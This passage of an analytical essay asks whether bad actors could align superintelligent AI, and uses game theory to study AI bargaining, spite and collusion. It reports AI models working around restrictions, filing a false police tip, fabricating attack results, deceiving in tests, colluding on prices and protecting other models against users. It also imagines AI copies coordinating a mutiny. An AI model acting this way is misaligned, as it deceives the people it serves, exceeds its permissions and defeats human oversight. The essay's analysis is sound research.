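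Anthropic has had similar trouble. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks a model's attempts to break out of a test and alerts a human.

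Some of what these companies call misalignment wouldn't bother a bad actor. A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of incidents during cybersecurity exercises. In a follow-up test, its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm had become more likely and attacked anyway. It stayed on its assigned task and didn't try to conceal anything. Anthropic considered this a serious fault, but a criminal who had ordered the attack would have got what he wanted. A bad actor has fewer things to get right than a responsible developer, because he doesn't need the AI to spare bystanders.

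A bad actor needs his AI to tell him the truth. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and it carried out 80% to 90% of the work. But it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work or secret discoveries that were actually public information. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down.

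Nothing suggests that Claude sabotaged the attackers on purpose. Models make things up for honest users too, and the model they used is more than a year old. But an attacker can at least check a password by trying it, while a ruler who asks his AI which of his generals is disloyal has no such test. If the AI invents an answer, he may find out only after he has had a loyal general shot.

### Would secrecy make it harder?

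No experiment compares secretive projects with open ones, so the case has to rest on what alignment work seems to need. One requirement is someone who can tell the leader that the model isn't ready. Jain could say publicly that Astra had fallen short, and the company gave up its launch date. In a project that picks its staff for loyalty more than ability, the same test results might never reach the leader, or staff might make them sound better first.

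It also helps to have people read what the model did. In the second part of the experiment with the three saboteurs, a researcher examined them alongside two harmless models without knowing which were which. With the help of an AI auditor, he identified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the AI auditor flagged only one saboteur, even though none of the three was trying to hide. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues add that the AI would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the Claude model that customers were using. Even so, a leader who replaces his researchers with AI to keep his secret would be removing the human review that caught two of the three saboteurs.

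A secretive project can't invite outside reviewers, and it would struggle to recruit alignment researchers, many of whom chose the field because they worry about projects like this. It could hire some of them by lying about its purpose, but it would have to keep up the lie while they studied what the model is for.

However, much of the work is free to copy. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and auditing tools, and Anthropic published the transcript from its cybersecurity assessment so that others could build on it. A malicious group can also download an open-weight model that a respectable developer has already trained to follow instructions well. For a system about as capable as last year's, the group might get most of the obedience that the developer got, at a small fraction of the cost.

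Copying existing alignment methods doesn't take the group as far as superintelligence, because no finished method exists. OpenAI had all the published research and whatever it keeps private, and Astra still deceived people in tests. The group would also have to alter what it copied. Companies train their models to be honest and to refuse to do serious harm, often in the same process, and a bad actor wants to remove the refusals but keep the model honest, at least toward himself. Lamerton and Roger managed something like this for one narrow behaviour, and it worked about 70% of the time, but nobody has shown that it can work for an AI that runs a country.

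## Would a bad actor want its AI to cooperate with other AIs?

An AI that does exactly what its owner wants can still end up in a ruinous conflict with someone else's AI. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows this with a game called the Traveler's Dilemma.

Two AIs each provide one part of a service and choose that part's quality, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse part. Each AI's score is the quality of the whole service, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one. If the parts are equally good, the AIs split the bonus.

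When both choose 7, each scores 9. But either could choose 6 instead and score 10, and then the other would do better by choosing 5. They keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and score only 2 each. At that point, neither can gain by raising its quality unilaterally.

These AIs have almost the same goals. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each could also be perfectly aligned with a different group of people, where the two groups disagree slightly. Each group would already have the AI it asked for, so making either AI more obedient wouldn't help. People who play games like this often stop well short of the logical end, but typical learning algorithms, which maximize only their own score, would go all the way to 0.

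Two dictators would disagree strongly. Whether they should want AIs that cooperate with each other depends on how much they would gain by not fighting.

### What enemies can gain from a deal

The usual way to answer this question comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts by noting that war destroys lives and resources on all sides, so both sides should prefer to agree on the likely result without fighting.

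Suppose rulers A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, fighting is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. If they agree instead that A gets a share x, both do better than by fighting whenever

p − a < x < p + b.

This range of possible deals is a + b wide. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of winning all of it, but the fight costs each of them $20. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

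In this model, even a completely selfish owner would want an AI that can find such a deal and get the other side to keep it.

However, a and b include only what the rulers themselves lose. Fearon sets aside the case of leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thinks it is very important in practice. A bad actor is quite likely to be such a leader, and an army of robots would reduce his own losses even further. a and b are also measured relative to the prize, so if the winner gets lasting control of the world, even the losses from a terrible war might seem small, and the range of deals would be narrow.

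### Why they might fight anyway

As long as war causes any loss, though, some deal should be better for both sides than fighting. So Fearon asks what could stop rational leaders from reaching one.

They may not know how strong the other side is. Suppose each ruler would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins, and B thinks A is equally likely to have a 50% or an 80% chance of winning. A weak A would settle for 0.4, while a strong A would hold out for 0.7. If B offers 0.7, he keeps 0.3 for certain. If he offers 0.4, he keeps 0.6 when A is weak but has to fight when A is strong, which is worth only 0.1 to him. The low offer is worth 0.35 on average, so B makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war. A strong A could say he is strong, but a weak A would say the same to get a better offer, so B has no reason to believe either.

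AI may make this problem worse, because satellite photographs of a data center can't show how capable the AI inside it is.

The rulers may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for ten years, and a war would leave each side worse off by 0.1 a year. A has an even chance of winning today, but his AI is improving quickly, and next year he will have a 90% chance. If B fights now, he can expect 0.4 a year, or 4 in total. If he waits, his expected gain from fighting will fall to zero, so A will no longer have to offer him anything. The most B could get by waiting is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth only 1, so he attacks. Both rulers would do better if they split the prize equally every year, but nobody could make A keep a promise to do so once he was stronger.

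Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power like this one can explain preventive wars, surprise attacks by a side that gains from striking first, and wars over things that will make their owner stronger in future disputes. A race to superintelligence could involve all three. If AI speeds up its own development, power could shift in months instead of decades, which would leave little time to negotiate.

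Some prizes are also hard to divide, and control of a superintelligence might seem to be one of them. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon doubts that it occurred to anyone to let the candidates take turns. But rulers can usually compensate each other in some other way, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to divide up construction contracts.

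A and B could likewise hold a lottery with the same odds as a war. A would get p on average instead of p − a, and B would get 1 − p instead of 1 − p − b, so both would gain. But the loser could reject the result and fight anyway. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case of promises that nobody can trust.

### What AI could change

AIs might be much better than people at proving what they know and at keeping their promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton suggests that AIs could let their rivals inspect copies of them. If this would reveal too much, both sides could send copies to inspect each other and report back only what they need for a deal. To make a treaty binding, they could jointly build a new AI whose goal is to carry it out.

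Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how two programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even with no later rounds in which to punish defection. The simplest method is for each program to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. This fails if the programs differ in any detail, so Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program that cooperates unconditionally 1% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates the other program and copies what it does.

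When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on. At every step there is a 1% chance that the chain ends in cooperation, and the programs then copy that choice back up the chain. If one program always betrayed its partner, the partner would betray it 99% of the time. Suppose each program earns 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual betrayal and 4 for betraying a cooperator. The program that always betrays would then average 1.03 points instead of 3.

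A bad actor would take a risk by letting rivals inspect his AI. They might learn what he built it for, and if they got a full copy, they could run it themselves.

Obedience also makes an AI's promises harder to trust. If a ruler can order his AI to break a treaty, anyone who inspects the AI will see this and trust its promises no more than they trust his. To make its promises credible, he would have to give up some of his power to change its orders. A company might accept this to get a good contract, just as it accepts that a court can enforce one. Someone who wants a superintelligence so that he never has to answer to anybody would probably find it much harder to accept.

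Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AIs might not use these methods:

- Building a more transparent AI takes time, and a developer in a close race may fear falling behind.
- AIs may become able to start a destructive war before they can inspect one another or redesign themselves.
- Some AIs may be so complex that nobody can find out how willing they are to fight without running expensive simulations.

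Reliably keeping promises can also cause wars. If two AIs each commit to fight unless they get at least 60% of the prize, before learning what the other has done, they will fight even though both would prefer an even split. Each could add a backup rule for settling clashing demands, but those rules might clash too.

A brilliant and loyal AI might warn its owner before any of this happened, if it is good at predicting how other AIs will react. But an owner who has seen his AI outperform his staff at almost everything could easily assume it is just as good at this, even if it isn't. He may also let it act without asking him, because he fears a rival's AI will react faster than he can.

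### Bargaining with someone who hates you

Fearon's result depends on both sides seeing war as a loss. He allows an exception for sides that enjoy fighting "for its own sake", but a bad actor might instead enjoy the harm that fighting does to his enemy. The following extension of the model only illustrates how much this matters.

Suppose each ruler subtracts k times the other's payoff from his own. A deal that gives A a share x is then worth x − k(1 − x) to him, and fighting is worth (p − a) − k(1 − p − b). He prefers the deal when

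x > p − (a − kb) / (1 + k).

The same steps show that B prefers the deal when

x < p + (b − ka) / (1 + k).

The width of the range is the difference between these limits:

(a + b)(1 − k) / (1 + k).

If only A is spiteful, B's limit stays at p + b, and the width is (a + b) / (1 + k). With a = b = 0.1, the widths are as follows.

| Spite (k) | Both rulers are spiteful | Only one ruler is spiteful |
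|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

When k is 1, each ruler cares as much about hurting the other as about helping himself. Whatever pleases one then displeases the other equally, so no deal can be better for both. If only one ruler is spiteful, there are always deals that are better for both, because the other would still give something up to avoid a war.

But A's rival has to give up a larger share. Without spite, A would accept any share above p − 0.1. With spite at k = 1, he refuses anything below p. So even an owner who feels no hatred could get better terms by making his AI spiteful, as long as his rival doesn't do the same. If both do it, the whole range of deals they would both accept disappears.

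Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an AI would be so spiteful that it would lose nothing by going to war. Milder spite is still dangerous because it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which leaves less room for mistakes. If the range is 0.2 wide, two rulers can disagree somewhat about their chances of winning and still find a deal, but they can disagree much less if it is 0.07 wide.

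An AI could also become spiteful without anyone intending it. If developers keep the AIs that do best relative to others, an AI can succeed by hurting its competitors as well as by doing better itself. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) suggests that training an AI only on games in which one side's gain is the other's loss might make it spiteful. A military dictator might well train his AI on war games of this kind.

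### Would AIs make themselves cooperative?

Some people who work on AI safety expect this problem to solve itself. An AI that others can't trust to keep a deal will miss out on good deals. If it can rewrite itself, it therefore has a reason to become more cooperative, as long as it sees even a small chance that other AIs will do the same. On this view, an owner needs only an obedient AI, because that AI can work out how to cooperate or design a successor that cooperates.

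*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) similarly suggests that an AI might change its own goals to become better at cooperating, bargaining and making promises. This would only work if other AIs could see at least part of its goals.

They also say that such changes could make an AI better at threats and blackmail. An AI that really wants revenge doesn't have to convince anyone that it would take revenge even when this harms its other interests. As the spite calculation shows, this can get it a better deal from a rival who isn't spiteful. An AI that can rewrite itself could therefore become more trustworthy or more vicious, depending on which benefits it more.

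A bad actor might not allow either kind of change. If his AI adopted new goals to appeal to its trading partners, it would no longer aim only at what he wants. He would have to decide whether the better deals were worth the loss of control, and he might have to rely on the AI to tell him how much control he was losing.

### Making threats harmless

An owner who expects threats could try to limit the damage from those his enemies carry out. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a method called a safe Pareto improvement. (A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.) As Forethought explains, the method is meant to leave the bargaining unchanged but replace some harmful outcomes with less harmful ones.

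One way to do this is to give an AI a surrogate goal. In Clifton's example, the AI learns to treat a threat to run computer simulations of clouds as seriously as a threat to something its owner cares about. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to destroy a city unless its ruler pays him. If the ruler's AI gives in to cloud threats exactly as often as it gives in to threats against the city, the blackmailer can threaten to simulate clouds and expect just as much money. If the negotiations fail, he runs the simulations instead of destroying the city. This is "safe" because the ruler doesn't have to predict how the bargaining will go. It goes as it would have without the surrogate goal, except that the worst outcome is now harmless.

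A selfish owner has good reasons to want his AI to have a surrogate goal, since it protects what he values and doesn't require him to give the blackmailer anything extra. But it works only if the blackmailer believes the AI will respond to threats about clouds. If the AI obeys its owner, the blackmailer may suspect the owner will tell it at the last moment to ignore those threats. The owner also has to be sure his AI won't give in more often than before, because that would encourage more threats. And he has to be sure later versions of the AI will keep the surrogate goal.

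Forethought lists two open questions about safe Pareto improvements, which are when ordinary rational agents would use them and how to make them credible while people are still involved in the decisions. These improvements seem most likely to help when both sides are selfish. A sadistic blackmailer would not want to switch to clouds, because he would enjoy destroying the city if the ruler refused to pay.

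### Cooperation against everybody else

Fearon's range contains the deals that A and B prefer to fighting each other, whether or not anybody else would like them. Two dictators with cooperative AIs might avoid a war by dividing up their neighbours, and better tools for making deals would help them do it.

An AI that can make more credible promises can also make more credible threats. Clifton warns that if AIs become somewhat better at making commitments, their owners may threaten others more often, and the total damage could rise even if each threat is more likely to succeed without violence. A bad actor may have more use for this ability than a peaceful owner does, because he has more reason to threaten people.

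AIs have already cooperated at other people's expense in experiments. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) collects several recent results. Fish and colleagues found that AI agents built on language models settled on higher prices than competition would produce in markets with only a few sellers, without anyone arranging it. In a study by Lin and colleagues, such agents divided the markets for several products among themselves. Bertrand and colleagues proved mathematically that certain simple learning programs come to collude when they train against copies of themselves.

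Tonini and Galke found that competition between groups led language-model agents to cooperate. The same effect could help an alliance of bad actors cooperate well against a common enemy. Trivedi and colleagues add that the experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed rules, in which the agents could identify their partners. Cooperation is easiest under these conditions.

Cooperation can also collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players on a social network hear about one another's betrayals and can punish them. As the model's conditions gradually changed, the number of players who could sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from all to none. All these results come from simple games and markets, so they are weak evidence about superintelligences with malicious owners. They do suggest that AIs' behavior toward one another depends heavily on the situation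 their owners put them in.

A bad actor could be harmed if its AI cooperates with other AIs. For example, some agents in Anthropic's case studies disobeyed users to protect another model. A dictator who runs his army on thousands of copies of one AI has a particular reason to worry, because the copies might be able to cooperate without communicating.

Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that an AI facing a copy of itself may reason that the copy will probably make the same decision it does, so it should cooperate if both would do better that way. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the AI's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. But an AI that accepted it could apply it to a mutiny. Each copy could conclude that the others would rebel when it did, without having to find allies and risk talking to an informer, as human soldiers would.

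A bad actor would probably want an AI that can make and keep deals with rivals' AIs when the actor tells it to, but that never makes deals with any AI without the actor's knowledge. Nobody has shown how to train a superintelligence to do both.

### If the AI obeys nobody

A bad actor who loses control of his AI would have to hope that it had its own reasons to cooperate with people. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that an AI might cooperate even if it didn't care about people at all. His example is an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from people or steal it.

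If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI will trade. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals of similar strength. People can move to another AI's territory if theirs steals too much, so the AI may prefer to take a smaller share each year. If it gets S by stealing everything once, s in each later year after people have left, and T in each year that it takes only a moderate share, it will hold back when

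δ(S − s) ≥ S − T,

where δ is again the weight it gives to next year. If stealing everything yields 10 now and 2 a year afterwards, while taking a moderate share yields 6 every year, the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5.

The same condition applies when people have nowhere else to go, perhaps because the AIs have agreed not to compete for them. If an AI takes everything, it gets less later, because people have no reason to produce more than they need. Thompson expects a patient AI to behave like a dictator who taxes his subjects but leaves them enough to keep working. Even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance if people refused to produce any extra until it did.

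He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about what they might produce later. So he warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers recommend for safety, could make a powerful AI more dangerous.

Thompson accepts, however, that an AI with a long-term interest in what people produce might enslave them. His argument also depends on people remaining useful. He argues that an AI could be better than people at everything and still leave some work to them, because its own time would be better spent on other things. But people need land, energy and food, and the AI might get more zinc by using those resources for robots. If robots brought in 7 units a year after the AI had taken everything, while taxing people brought in only 6, the AI would gain more by taking everything,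 however patient it was.

Trivedi and colleagues are much less optimistic, because they doubt that AI trained in the usual way would handle such situations well. Developers mostly train and test AI on a world that doesn't react to it. Once many people use the AI, everyone else adapts, and the patterns it learned stop working. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a Friday evening in 2027 when competing AIs make fake restaurant bookings to get the best tables for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Every AI has done its job, but hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty.

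Trivedi and colleagues think even a cleverer AI would struggle to predict these reactions, because nobody has data on a situation the AI itself is about to create, and people who know it is predicting them may act differently. They also reject the idea that competition will weed out uncooperative AIs. That works when the same partners meet again and can recognise and punish a cheat, but AIs often deal with strangers or through intermediaries.

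The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Thompson assumes that the AI understands how people will respond and that the incentives are right, so it doesn't have to be cooperative by nature. Trivedi and colleagues argue that AIs may misjudge those responses and that the right incentives are often missing. Thompson's results depend on people being able to punish the AI, move away or withhold what it wants, so he would presumably agree that an AI is dangerous when people can do none of these things.

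A bad actor's AI seems especially likely to fail on both counts. If he develops it in secret, it will get little practice with people and AIs that can respond to it. He will also want to stop people from punishing it or escaping from it, since they could use the same means against him.

Thompson's model also applies to a ruler whose superintelligence obeys him perfectly. If his machines produce everything he wants, he gains nothing by leaving his subjects enough to live on. A sadistic ruler never wanted their resources anyway.
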